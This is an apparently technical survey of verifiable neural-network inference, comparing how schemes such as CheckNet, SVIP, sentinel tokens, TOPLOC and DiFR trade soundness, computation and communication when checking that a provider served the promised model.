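# Trade-offs between security level, computation and communication in verifiable deep learning inference

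## What it means to verify an inference, and what is paid for it

Verifiable inference lets someone check whether a neural network's answer came from the promised network when another party did the computing. Inference means running a trained network on an input, and the weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that define the network. Every scheme has three roles. The provider, which the client has no reason to trust, runs the model and returns the answer. Cryptographers call the provider a "prover" when it also makes a proof. The client sends the input and wants assurance about the answer. The verifier examines whatever evidence comes with the answer. The verifier is often the client but can also be an auditor, and some kinds of evidence convince anyone who later gets a copy.

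Without evidence, the client sees only the answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a user who cannot tell whether the answer came from the promised model, whether a routing service substituted a cheaper one, or whether an attacker altered the text before it arrived. The quality of the writing does not settle this, because the cheaper model also writes well.

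### What can go wrong

Most deviations save the provider money. The simplest is running a smaller model under the same name, which is the example *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) starts with. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a verification system for commercial language models, lists many more: storing weights in fewer bits than advertised (quantization), skipping layers, silently dropping earlier turns of a conversation, shortening the hidden reasoning phase, and returning a stored answer to a previous request. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) adds cutting answers short and making random choices with different randomness than the provider promised.

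Altering the output is a different sort of deviation, in which the provider runs the whole model and then edits the result. This takes more computation than returning the result unchanged. *CheckNet* (Comiter, Teerapittayanon and Kung, 2019) already distinguished "lazy" third parties from "adversarial" ones, and the distinction still matters because an argument that the provider gains nothing by cheating covers only the lazy kind. Song, for instance, expressly excludes from the guarantee small edits made to the output after an honest computation.

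A nonce guards against replay with little overhead. The client attaches a fresh random number, at least 128 bits long in Song's design, to its request. The evidence must match that number, so an old answer fails the check because its evidence was made for a different nonce.

Some deviations are unintentional. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that prevented the most likely tokens from being chosen and went unnoticed for weeks. It also describes outside vendors of the Kimi K2 model whose tool use, measured by coarse statistics, matched a reference implementation only 61–72%. Bugs do not adapt to evade a check, so a much weaker check is enough to detect them.

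### What the provider is supposed to compute

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. A forward pass sends these lists through a stack of layers, the last of which yields a score for every possible next token. Solberg writes out the steps of one layer of the Qwen2 family of open models. The layer rescales a token's list and multiplies it by weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query with the keys of the tokens up to that point, uses the results to take a weighted average of their values, multiplies the average by another matrix, and adds the product to the original list. The layer then rescales this sum, multiplies it by weight matrices to get a much longer list, applies a fixed nonlinear function to some of the entries, multiplies by another matrix to return to the original length,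 and adds the result to the sum. The trace consists of all the values computed along the way. In Solberg's version of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-32B, the trace for 16,384 tokens contains about 600 billion numbers.

Nearly all the arithmetic is matrix multiplication. Qwen2.5-32B has 64 layers and works on lists of 5,120 numbers, which expand to 27,648 in the second half of each layer. From these dimensions, one token needs about 488 million multiplications per layer in products with weight matrices. For a token at position 4,096, the comparison with earlier tokens adds about 42 million, also in matrix products. Everything else (rescaling, exponentials, the fixed curve, additions) involves roughly a quarter of a million numbers, with a few operations on each. Matrix products therefore account for well over 99% of the work. This helps verification because a randomized test of a matrix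 product takes about as much computation as reading the matrices, far less than multiplying them.

A language model can process all prompt tokens in parallel, a step called prefill, but it has to generate the answer one token at a time because each new token depends on the previous ones. Karvonen and colleagues put the throughput of prefill at 3 to 5 times that of token-by-token generation. A verifier who already has the finished answer can process the prompt and answer together in prefill, so rerunning the model takes the verifier less computing time than the original run took the provider.

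The rerun will not match exactly. Computers round when they add fractions, so the order of addition changes the last digits, and that order depends on the hardware, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. In one experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, the same input was run through the same 235-billion-parameter model 1,000 times, always taking the top-scoring token, and produced 80 different outputs. A scheme can allow a tolerance, which is a numerical difference that the check accepts. Or it can replace the model with a version that uses integer arithmetic, so that every honest run gives exactly the same result. This integer version is a slightly different model, and the check is only meaningful if the provider serves it.

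### Two meanings of "security level"

The choice between a tolerance and an exact integer version largely explains why the literature uses "security level" for two quantities.

In cryptography, a scheme is sound if no provider with feasible computing power can get a false claim accepted with more than a small probability. The highest probability such a provider can achieve is the soundness error, ε. The security level in bits is log₂(1/ε), so 40 bits means an error of 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. This bound covers even cheating strategies that nobody has thought of yet, as long as the cryptographic assumptions hold.

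A security level applies to a particular claim, however, so forty bits of security in Solberg and forty bits in Song do not guarantee the same thing. Solberg's claim is that a committed integer model produced exactly these tokens. Song's is that less than a set fraction of the computation was bad. At the default setting, this claim remains true even if a provider skips just under half of the counted work on every request.

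In the statistical tradition, the security level describes how well a scheme detects a given list of attacks. Karvonen and colleagues frame this as a hypothesis test. The verifier reruns the model, computes a score for how much the provider's answer differs from its own, and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold chosen on honest runs. The detection probability is the chance that one particular deviation sets off the alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of honest answers that do. Lowering the threshold raises both. Papers often summarize performance across all thresholds with the AUC, the area under the curve of detection probability against false alarm rate. The AUC equals the chance that a random dishonest answer scores higher than a random honest one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance.

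Comiter and colleagues report an AUC of 0.95 for detecting altered outputs of a small image classifier, and 0.88 for detecting replayed ones. These figures cannot be converted to a security level in bits, such as 40 bits.

An AUC does not determine a detection probability. One check could catch 90% of attacks with no false alarms and guess on the rest. Another could catch every attack while rejecting 10% of honest answers, with its detection rate falling in proportion to its false alarm rate as the threshold tightens. Both have an AUC of 0.95, but at a 1% false alarm rate the first catches 90% of attacks and the second catches 10%.

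Repeating a check multiplies its miss rates only if the misses are independent. Suppose a paper reports a detection probability of 95%. Taken as a soundness error, the 5% miss rate is 4.3 bits of security, and ten independent repetitions would give more than 40. But a cheater who has found an alteration the check cannot detect will use it every time, and all ten checks will miss it. The 5% is an average over the attacks tested, while soundness depends on the worst case. Repetition also increases false alarms, and at 1% per check, ten checks reject almost 10% of honest providers.

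The statistical figures are still useful. Karvonen and colleagues detect a model quantized to 4 bits with an AUC above 0.999 from 300 tokens of output, so passing their test is strong evidence against that deviation or a similar fault. However, the result does not bound the chance that a provider who has read the paper could cheat undetected.

### Commitments, finite fields and retries

Schemes that aim for soundness share a few tools. The first is the commitment, a short value that fixes a large body of data so that its owner cannot change it later. The usual construction is a hash tree. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string, typically 32 bytes, and nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same string. The provider hashes each piece of the data, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one string, the root, is left. To open a single piece later,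 the provider sends it along with the neighbouring hash at each level, and the verifier recomputes the path up to the root. For a billion pieces, the provider sends 30 neighbouring hashes, which total less than a kilobyte.

A provider may commit to the weights once per model and to the trace once per request. These commitments prevent the provider from changing the weights or trace after it learns what the verifier will ask. They don't show that either is correct, since a provider can compute a valid root over a nonsensical trace.

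The questions usually use numbers from a finite field. The simplest such field is the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, with every result reduced to its remainder after division by p, and systems also use larger fields built from these. Fields are useful because two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d points. If the provider's claim amounts to "these two polynomials are equal", the verifier can test it at one random point, and a false claim survives with probability at most d divided by the size of the field. For degree 100, this bound is about one in 21 million with a 31-bit prime and around 2⁻¹¹⁷ with a field of size 2¹²⁴. Field size is therefore a security parameter, a setting that lowers the soundness error when increased but slows arithmetic. Solberg keeps the trace in the 31-bit field, where arithmetic is fast, and draws the random points from the larger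 one.

Small fields make overflow a risk, because arithmetic is done modulo p and numbers that reach p wrap round to zero. In Solberg's integer model, one sum inside the attention step can reach 2³⁰, and p is about 2³¹, so there is little headroom. If some step could overflow, an equation might hold modulo p but be false for the actual integers, and a cheater could change the computation and still pass verification. The designer therefore has to prove bounds on the values in every step.

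In an interactive check, the verifier picks random questions after the provider has committed, and it sees if the provider fails one. In a non-interactive check, the provider derives the questions itself by hashing everything it has sent so far, a method known as the Fiat–Shamir transform. The result is a file that anyone can check at any time.

In a non-interactive scheme, a cheating provider can retry in private. It can assemble a false proof, hash it to get the verifier's question and, if that question would expose the lie, change an irrelevant detail and hash again. If one attempt succeeds with probability ε, then Q attempts succeed with probability up to Qε. Twenty bits of security would be comfortable in a live exchange, but offline they can be broken after about a million attempts, or 17 minutes at a thousand attempts per second. A non-interactive scheme therefore needs a far lower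 error per attempt. Published bit counts differ in whether they account for retries. Solberg's 103 bits do not, while Song's 40 bits already allow for 2⁶⁴ attempts. With the same allowance, Solberg's 103 bits come down to 39.

### Who holds the weights

The tools a client can use from this set depend on who has the model. Sometimes the client owns the model and rents only the machine, as in Comiter and colleagues' setting, and can modify the model in advance to make checking easier. With an open model, whose weights anyone can download, the client or an auditor can rerun the computation. Either can also recompute the weight commitment to confirm that the provider committed to the published model.

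Most of these methods don't work for clients of a closed model. Song points out that rerunning and fingerprint schemes need the weights, the complete input including hidden instructions, and the random seed, none of which an ordinary API client has. The remaining options are hardware that attests to the software running on it, or a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the verifier without revealing the weights. The proof has to be zero-knowledge because an ordinary one can leak the weights. Each of Solberg's proofs reveals a few random entries of the encoded weights, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal the entire model. A commitment to secret weights shows the client that the model hasn't changed, but someone with access to the weights still has to establish that it is the model the provider advertised.

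### What to count

"Overhead" in a paper's abstract is usually one number, and a deployer pays in at least six ways.

- Provider computation, given as a multiple of plain inference. The multiple depends on the baseline. Solberg reports proofs that take 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens in an integer serving engine built for the purpose. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives 72 times per GPU for that system against a fast commercial-style server, and 94 at the heaviest load. The two papers' multiples do not rank the two systems.
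- Verifier computation. For a rerun this is a full prefill, with hardware that can hold the model. Solberg's verifier needs 19 to 56 seconds on one processor core and no weights.
- Bytes per request. Fingerprints of internal values run to 5–20 bytes per token, according to Karvonen and colleagues, so at most 82 kilobytes for 4,096 tokens. Solberg's proof for a sequence of that length is 134.8 MiB.
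- Setup, the work done once per model and spread over later requests. Song's setup proof took an hour on a consumer GPU for a model of only 0.6 billion parameters. New weights mean a new setup.
- Storage. Song's encoded weights take up to 64 bytes per parameter, which would be two terabytes for a 32-billion-parameter model. Computation can stand in for storage: Solberg's prover recomputes parts of the trace that would not fit in memory.
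- Delay. In one of Song's tests the model answered in 5.5 seconds and the proof took about 570. The client either waits or acts on an answer that may later turn out to be false.

Proving only some answers reduces the provider's extra computation but does not eliminate it. At an audit rate of 1%, the provider proves one answer in a hundred but must record the trace of every answer, because it does not know in advance which ones the verifier will pick. On a 4-billion-parameter model, Song measured throughput losses between 1% and 13% from recording alone.

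The schemes differ mainly in where the burden of verification falls. Learned hashes and redundant outputs require preparing the model beforehand. Fingerprint schemes require the verifier to rerun the model, while full cryptographic proofs put the extra computation on the provider. With spot checks, the provider only has to commit to the whole trace and prove a random part of it, but the client risks missing cheating too small for the sample to catch. Other schemes use more bandwidth because the provider sends intermediate results for the client to check. The remaining schemes rely on secure hardware, duplicate runs by other providers, or deposits that a cheater stands to lose.

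## Checking outputs with learned hashes and redundant outputs

A client that owns the model can prepare it in advance to make cheating detectable in the answers. In CheckNet, which Comiter and colleagues published in 2019, the client alters the last layer of its network and gives the network to a provider, who runs it like any other. The client then checks each answer with a little arithmetic. Comiter and colleagues advertised security levels that users could adjust to fit their computing and communication limits. CheckNet is now mainly of historical interest, but it is still the clearest early example of a scheme with adjustable settings.

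The case for such a light check is strongest on small devices such as phones and sensors, which gain nothing from borrowing a stranger's processor to classify a photo if verifying the answer takes longer than computing it. Of the alternatives at the time, *SafetyNets* (Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, 2017) could prove an inference correct only for networks that can be represented as arithmetic circuits, and *Slalom* (Tramer and Boneh, 2018) needed trusted hardware. CheckNet works with ordinary networks in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. It misses some cheating, but a client that catches nine bad answers in ten will soon stop using a neighbour who keeps returning them. *VeriSplit* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) addresses a similar use case, in which a smart camera borrows an idle gaming console, but it verifies by commitments and partial recomputation.

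### HashCheck and CrossCheck

HashCheck, one of CheckNet's two parts, is meant to catch a provider who never ran the model on the client's input. The client keeps two functions, f and g, secret. The function g multiplies the model's output by a fixed random matrix and reduces each entry of the result to one bit, giving an l-bit string called a bithash. Random projections roughly preserve distances, so similar outputs get similar bithashes. The function f is a small network with one hidden layer that tries to predict the bithash from the input alone. To train f, the client runs the full model on a data set, applies g to every output and uses the resulting bits as targets.

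When the client receives an answer y to an input x, it computes f(x) and g(y) and counts the bits that differ. It accepts the answer if the count is at most a threshold T_h. The client has to tolerate some differences because f only approximates the bithash. It can also train N_h pairs of functions and require the answer to pass the check for every pair.

CrossCheck is meant to catch a provider who runs the model and then edits the result. An ordinary ten-class classifier has ten output nodes, and the node with the largest value decides the class, so the provider can change "cat" to "dog" just by raising the dog node's value. CrossCheck replaces the ten nodes with a much larger number, N_o. The client secretly draws N_s sets of nodes, each with one node for each of the N_c classes, and retrains the last layer until every set classifies correctly on its own. The sets can overlap, so a node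 may stand for "cat" in one set and "truck" in another, and nodes that belong to no set serve as decoys. Each set votes for a class, and the client accepts the majority class if at least T_c sets voted for it.

The client needs both HashCheck and CrossCheck. A small edit to the output may flip few or no bits of the bithash, so HashCheck can miss it. CrossCheck cannot detect a valid output that belongs to a different input.

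### The settings and their costs

CheckNet has six settings. The client can change the thresholds T_h and T_c at any time without any retraining. Changing the bithash length or the number of pairs requires training new hash functions. Changing the output nodes or the sets requires retraining the last layer, sending it to the provider again, and training new hash functions.

| Setting, when raised | Detection | Computation | Bytes per request |
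|---|---|---|---|
| Bithash length l | Better | Client's hashing grows in proportion | No change |
| Hash pairs N_h | Stricter, with more false alarms | Client's hashing grows in proportion | No change |
| Hash threshold T_h | Weaker, with fewer false alarms | No change | No change |
| Output nodes N_o | Better, because sets overlap less | Last layer and g both grow | Grow in proportion |
| Number of sets N_s | Worse in tests at a fixed N_o, but the sets are harder to work out | A few more votes to count | No change |
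| Vote threshold T_c | Stricter, with more false alarms | No change | No change |

Comiter and colleagues give the computation HashCheck needs as O(N_h l N_o), so it grows in proportion to each of the three quantities. With one pair, 64 bits and 100 output nodes, that is 6,400 multiplications. However, the formula seems to include only the computation for g. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, so if f has a hidden layer of 100 units, it needs over 300,000 multiplications.

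The provider does extra computation only in the last layer, where it rises from O(N_c p) to O(N_o p), with p the number of values that enter the layer. Going from 10 nodes to 100 multiplies this layer's computation by ten, but the layer normally accounts for a small part of an image network's total. Communication grows from O(N_c) to O(N_o).

Comiter and colleagues report that, for the image classifier AlexNet on a ten-class task, HashCheck adds about 1% to the multiply-accumulate operations of inference and 2.9 kB to communication. The added communication is tiny in either unit, but "2.9 kB" may be a mistake for 2.9 kilobits, since 90 extra outputs at four bytes each come to 360 bytes, or 2,880 bits.

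### Test results

Comiter and colleagues tested the neural networks AlexNet and MobileNet on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten classes. They used 100 output nodes, 30 sets and 64-bit hashes, and simulated three attacks. In the random attack, the provider makes up plausible output values without running the model. In the targeted attack, it runs the model and raises some nodes above the previous maximum to change the class. In the replay attack, it returns the model's genuine output for another image.

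| Attack | AUC, MobileNet | AUC, AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Targeted | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Replay | 0.88 | 0.87 |

Replays are the hardest to catch because only HashCheck applies to them. Some are harmless, since an old answer for a dog photo is also right for a new dog photo. If replays come from random images in ten equally common classes, a tenth of them are harmless. A check that did no better than chance on this tenth and separated all the others perfectly would have an AUC of 0.95. The measured AUCs of 0.87 and 0.88 suggest that HashCheck also misses replays that give the wrong class. Part of the gap could be due to the coarseness of the curves, because Comiter and colleagues tried only seven evenly spaced values of each threshold, which puts neighbouring values of T_h more than ten bits apart.

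A detector with an AUC at this level can still perform very poorly at a low false alarm rate. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) deliberately corrupted half of their detector's training labels. Its AUC was still 0.8767, but it caught no substitutions at a false alarm rate of 1%. CheckNet's replay figures are consistent with anything from no detection to fairly good detection at such a low false alarm rate.

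False alarms are also a bigger problem here than in many other checks. If an honest answer fails the check, asking again will not help, because the network gives practically the same output for the same image and f makes the same wrong prediction. The client has to run the model itself or go without an answer.

CrossCheck's majority vote can also correct outputs altered by an attack. In a test on AlexNet with 100 sets and 32-bit hashes, Comiter and colleagues examined the targeted attacks that CheckNet failed to reject. With strict enough thresholds, the majority class was correct about as often as the original model's answer without any attack.

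### The two probability bounds

Comiter and colleagues also derived a formula for each part. For HashCheck, they assume that the provider guesses and that each bit of the guess independently matches f(x) with probability ½. The guess passes if at least l − T_h of its l bits match. With 64 bits and a threshold of 16, at least 48 must match, which happens with probability 3.9 × 10⁻⁵, or about one in 26,000. The printed formula is 1 − F(l − T_h; l, ½), where F is the cumulative binomial distribution. It gives 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ because it leaves out guesses with exactly 48 matches, which the check accepts.

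Against this guesser, a longer hash is more secure. If the client always tolerates errors in up to a quarter of the bits, the chance of passing falls from 0.35% at 32 bits to 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ at 64 bits and about 6 × 10⁻⁹ at 128 bits. Going from 64 to 128 bits adds about 12.5 bits of security. Loosening the threshold quickly reduces security. At 64 bits, raising T_h from 16 to 24 increases the chance of passing to 3%.

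However, assuming fair, independent bits overstates the scheme's security. A network's outputs fall into clusters, one for each class, so their bithashes tend to agree on more than half the bits. If a provider can match each bit with probability 0.6, it passes the 64-bit check 0.9% of the time, and at 0.7 it passes 23% of the time. The bound also does not cover replays, because they are not random guesses.

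CrossCheck's formula is meant to give the chance that a provider who wants to turn class i into class j picks the right node in enough of the sets. Comiter and colleagues treat each set as an independent trial with success probability 1/N_c. With 30 sets, ten classes and a threshold of 15, the chance of picking the right node in at least 15 sets is 3.6 × 10⁻⁸. The printed formula, 1 − F(T_c; N_s, 1/N_c), again leaves out the case where the number of sets exactly equals the threshold. It gives 3.7 × 10⁻⁹, which is too small by a factor of almost ten.

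A more serious problem is that the proof of this bound assumes that N_s N_c is smaller than N_o, while in the tested setting N_s N_c is 300 and N_o is 100. The proof uses this assumption in its first step, the claim that a provider who knows which nodes the sets use does at least as well as one who does not. The remaining steps are the claim that separate sets are easier to attack than overlapping ones and a calculation of the probability for separate sets. In the tested setting, each node fills three places on average, so raising one node affects about three votes at once, and the votes are not independent. Meeting the condition with 30 sets would take more than 300 output nodes for ten classes and more than 30,000 for a thousand classes.

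The formula can mislead someone choosing a setting. With ten sets and a threshold of five, it gives a success probability of 0.16%, and tripling both numbers lowers this by a factor of about 46,000 with almost no overhead. But in the experiments, using more sets with the same number of output nodes made detection worse, because the same nodes had to serve conflicting purposes. To benefit from more sets, a client also has to add output nodes, which adds computation and communication.

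### What a better-informed provider could do

CheckNet assumes that the provider knows neither the hash functions nor the sets, and that it does not adapt. But the provider has the network and can run it on any image. To have a cat classified as a dog, it can run the network on a photo of a dog and return that output unchanged. Every set then votes as it would for a real dog, so the output passes CrossCheck. Comiter and colleagues note that an attacker who had learned the sets would produce something like a replay, but this attack works without learning them. Only HashCheck can then catch the replay, and it performed worst on replays.

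The three simulated attacks did not include running a smaller model in place of the promised one, which is the attack that worries clients of language models most. HashCheck's design looks weak against it. A provider could train a small network to imitate the 100 outputs. The client compares the imitation with the prediction of f, which is itself a small network. If the imitation is closer to the real output than f's prediction is, it should pass nearly as often as the real model would. Harder tasks make this worse, because f predicts less well and the client has to loosen T_h to avoid rejecting the real model's outputs.

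The secrets also have to stay hidden, because with 100 outputs and 64 bits, anyone who knows g can solve for an output with any bithash they want.

Comiter and colleagues argue that the method extends beyond classification, but they give figures only for classification with ten classes and mention similar trends on two other image data sets. A language model may have a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, so expanding its last layer tenfold, as in the tests, would mean returning 1.5 million numbers, or about 6 MB, for each token generated. Nobody appears to have published an independent test of CheckNet or a version for language models.

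### Later checks built on secrets

Of the later protocols, *SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024), designed for open language models, is the most similar to HashCheck. It requires evidence from inside the provider's model instead of trying to predict the output from the input. The client holds a secret 48-bit string, and the provider receives only an encoded form of it. The provider feeds this code and the model's last-layer values for the prompt through a small network and returns the resulting vector, about 4 KB per prompt. The client's software predicts a list of 128 numbers from the vector, computes the correct list from the prompt and the secret, and accepts if the two are close enough.

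In tests on five models of 13 to 70 billion parameters, SVIP wrongly rejected 3.0–4.4% of honest answers and wrongly accepted at most 2.44% of answers from six smaller models. The check took under 0.01 seconds. Sun and colleagues calculate that combining 30 queries brings both error rates below 10⁻⁵ if the queries are independent.

Unlike Comiter and colleagues, Sun and colleagues tested providers who adapt. When the scheme used no secret, an attacker who ran no model could compute a passing vector 99.9% of the time. With a secret, an attacker can still collect honest vectors and train an adapter that makes a small model imitate the large one. For Llama-2-13B, such adapters passed less than half the time after training on up to 400 prompts under one secret. SVIP therefore has a setting that CheckNet lacks, the number of queries before the client changes its secret. An attacker can also pose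 as many clients and learn to decode secrets. After 200,000 examples, it recovered between 12% and 40% of new secrets, depending on the model. Sun and colleagues set the limit at a 50% success rate and estimate that SVIP can handle 80 to 120 million queries before retraining, which takes less than 1.5 hours on one GPU. This limit is lenient, because a client whose secret the attacker has recovered gets no protection, however many queries it combines.

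Liu (2026) points out in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* that if the client asks for the vector only after receiving the answer, the provider can serve everyone from a model that needs less computation and run the promised one only when a check arrives. Liu closes this gap by making the provider commit to a summary of its internal values before it learns which positions the client will inspect. The commitment adds 224 bytes per request and increases computing time by 18.5% for a single request, or by at most 2.1% when the provider handles 32 together. A provider can still run the promised model for the commitment and send an answer from another one. Because this saves no computation, the scheme deters providers who want to save computation but not those who want to alter the answer.

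Like CrossCheck, SUMMARK, a scheme by Zhang and colleagues, uses secret overlapping sets. An auditor assigns each model a secret set of tokens, about 30% of the vocabulary, and trains a small add-on that makes the model use those tokens more often when it summarizes its reasoning. The auditor then counts them in the published summary. At a false alarm rate of 1%, this caught an average of 97.5% to 100% of substitutions, depending on the subject. Smaller overlaps between the sets make the models easier to tell apart but allow fewer models. The check covers only the summary, so the answer itself could come from elsewhere. An attacker who trained an imitation on observed summaries passed the check up to 63% of the time.

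*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran et al., 2026) adds hidden redundancy to the prompt instead. The client inserts K "sentinel" tokens at random positions and encrypts the prompt, so the provider cannot tell which tokens they are. The sentinels do not affect the rest of the text, and the client already knows what scores the promised model gives for them. Comparing with known scores separates honest from dishonest runs far more clearly than comparing with a learned prediction. Honest runs differed from the stored values by at most 10.9 on the paper's distance measure, while the closest dishonest run, which used the model after one further training step, differed by 471.

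Changing the number of sentinels, K, trades security against computation more predictably than changing CheckNet's settings. With a 100-token prompt and three sentinels, a provider who processes a random half of the tokens includes all three sentinels about 12% of the time. With ten sentinels this falls to 0.06%, while the extra tokens to process rise from 3% to 10% of the prompt. A provider who skips only one token still escapes detection 91% of the time with ten sentinels, but saves almost no computation. Most of the overhead comes from the encryption. Pal and colleagues report that their second protocol, "logit fingerprinting with noise", which also relies on hiding the prompt, is about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge proof for one forward pass of Llama-2-7B. But they estimate that such proofs require thousands of times as much computation as plain inference. Sentinels therefore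 add little overhead only when the client already encrypts the prompt for privacy.

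## Recomputing the model and comparing fingerprints

A verifier who holds the weights can run the promised model and compare results, without hidden sentinels or a learned prediction. The provider serves an unmodified model and does almost no extra work. The verifier runs one prefill pass over the prompt and the finished answer, and can check only a sample of answers.

The output text alone gives a verifier too little to compare. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish Llama-2-13B's answers from those of six smaller models. It rejected 36.1% of the genuine answers and accepted 58.9% of the smaller models' answers. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a classifier based on character patterns perfectly distinguished a 4-bit version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 from the original, but did barely better than chance on the 8-billion-parameter version (AUC 0.53).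 Recomputation schemes therefore compare either numbers from inside the model or the tokens chosen when the original run and the recomputation use the same random numbers.

### Why honest machines disagree

A floating-point number keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ loses the 0.1, so (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of thousands of terms. The GPU program that computes the product, called a kernel, splits each sum in a way that depends on the size of the job.

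Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces most of the variation in served models to batch size, the number of requests the server processes together. The same request in the same batch normally gives the same bits, but a client cannot control who else is using the server. This variation caused the 80 different answers to one prompt mentioned earlier. All 1,000 runs agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 runs gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Once two runs produce different tokens, they continue from different texts and soon have little in common.

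Results also differ across hardware. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, explain that the matrix units of successive Nvidia generations round in different, undocumented ways. They computed seven matrix products on three GPU types in 32-bit arithmetic with Nvidia's standard library, and no product was identical on all three. Where two GPUs disagreed, 88–99% of the entries differed, by at most five millionths of the output's scale. Rounding noise in bf16, the 16-bit format that most models use, is about 10,000 times larger. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that batch size, the number of GPUs and the GPU version all change answers. Cooper and colleagues report that accuracy on a mathematics contest varied by up to 9% across the 12 set-ups in that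 study.

Even on one machine, repeated runs of a model may give different outputs. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), 16 of 20 repeated GPU runs matched the first run token for token. A verifier that required exact equality would have rejected the other four, although they were honest.

### Fingerprints of activations

Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, compress activations, the numbers that make up the trace, in four steps.

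1. For every 32 tokens, the provider takes the output of the last hidden layer. In Llama-3.1-8B this is 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, or 262 kilobytes. It keeps only the 128 largest in magnitude.
2. It treats each of the 128 as a point, with the number's position as x and its 16-bit value as y, and finds the polynomial of degree at most 127 that passes through all of them. The arithmetic is in a finite field whose elements fit in 16 bits. The provider sends the 128 coefficients and a two-byte setting, 258 bytes in all, or about 8 per token.
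3. The verifier runs a prefill, finds its own 128 largest values and evaluates the polynomial at their positions. At a position that the provider also used, this returns the provider's value. Anywhere else it returns what is in effect a random number.
4. The verifier compares these values with its own. A floating-point number consists of an exponent, which gives its order of magnitude, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ or if, among the rest, the mantissas differ by more than 10 steps on average or 8 at the median.

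The polynomial saves space because it encodes positions and values together. Listing the positions separately would take another 272 bytes. The three thresholds set a generous tolerance. One mantissa step in bf16 is 0.4–0.8% of the value, so the average can be off by 4–8%.

Ong and colleagues report that this check separated honest runs from runs with a changed model, prompt or numerical precision without error, and that validation took 81 milliseconds. However, they list 8-bit arithmetic among the method's limits, and Karvonen and colleagues found that using one set of thresholds for all models fails to detect small deviations such as quantization.

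Karvonen and colleagues propose a simpler fingerprint, Activation-DiFR. The provider and verifier use a shared seed to generate the same random projection, which reduces a token's thousands of activations to k numbers, with k between 1 and 64 in the tests. The verifier measures the distance between the provider's k numbers and its own. As in HashCheck, the projection roughly preserves distances. Raising k or fingerprinting more tokens improves detection but increases communication proportionally.

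Karvonen and colleagues ran experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 2,000 prompts and answers of up to 512 tokens. The honest runs varied the GPU type, the number of GPUs and the serving software. One of the deviations was an 8-bit cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in half the usual space. The table gives the fewest bytes per token needed to detect this cache in batches of 32 tokens, for two target AUCs. They computed these AUCs only over false alarm rates below 1% and rescaled them so that 0.5 still corresponds to chance.

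| Provider and verifier | Activation-DiFR, AUC 0.95 | Activation-DiFR, AUC 0.999 | TOPLOC, AUC 0.95 | TOPLOC, AUC 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, both on H200 GPUs | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, both on H200 GPUs | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, provider on A100, verifier on H200 | 1.44 | 7.25 | 7.25 | 32 |

For Qwen3-30B-A3B at the higher target, a verifier needs 26 times fewer bytes if it uses the same GPU type as the provider. The choice between the two fingerprints saves far less.

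*LOGIC* (Singh, 2025) uses the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens as a fingerprint. The fingerprint takes 25–31 bytes per token, and the verifier recomputes only ten positions. SVIP does not rerun the model and needs only about 1.4 GB of GPU memory on the client's side. Sun and colleagues set its tolerance at the 95th percentile of distances for honest answers, so it rejects a few percent of honest answers.

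### Comparing tokens under a shared seed

Activation fingerprints require changes to the serving software, but Karvonen and colleagues' other method, Token-DiFR, needs only the answer and the random seed.

A model gives every possible next token i a score ℓᵢ. The widely used serving program vLLM draws a random number gᵢ for each token and picks the one with the largest total

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ,

where the temperature T sets how much chance influences the choice. The random numbers follow a distribution (Gumbel's) for which this rule picks each token with exactly the probability the model assigns to it. They also depend only on the seed, so a verifier who knows the seed can regenerate them. It runs a prefill, computes every zᵢ and finds its own winner, t̂. If the provider chose t\*, the token's score is the margin

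δ = z(t̂) − z(t\*).

The margin is zero when the provider and the verifier chose the same token, and slightly above zero when rounding flipped a near-tie. A large margin means the provider's token scored well below the verifier's choice, which rounding rarely causes. The verifier caps very large margins so that a few outliers do not dominate the average.

On Llama-3.1-8B, 99.9% of margins from honest inference were at most 0.12, while with 4-bit weights 1% of margins exceeded 1.04. The provider sends no extra bytes. Karvonen and colleagues point out that with a shared seed, a verifier can check any logged request later.

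Fixing the seed also prevents an easy way to cheat. Without a fixed seed, the verifier can still measure how improbable the answer's tokens are on average under the promised model. But a provider with a quantized model can adjust the temperature until this average matches what the verifier expects. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.1-8B, detection by average improbability fell to nearly chance, while Token-DiFR still worked.

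### How evidence accumulates

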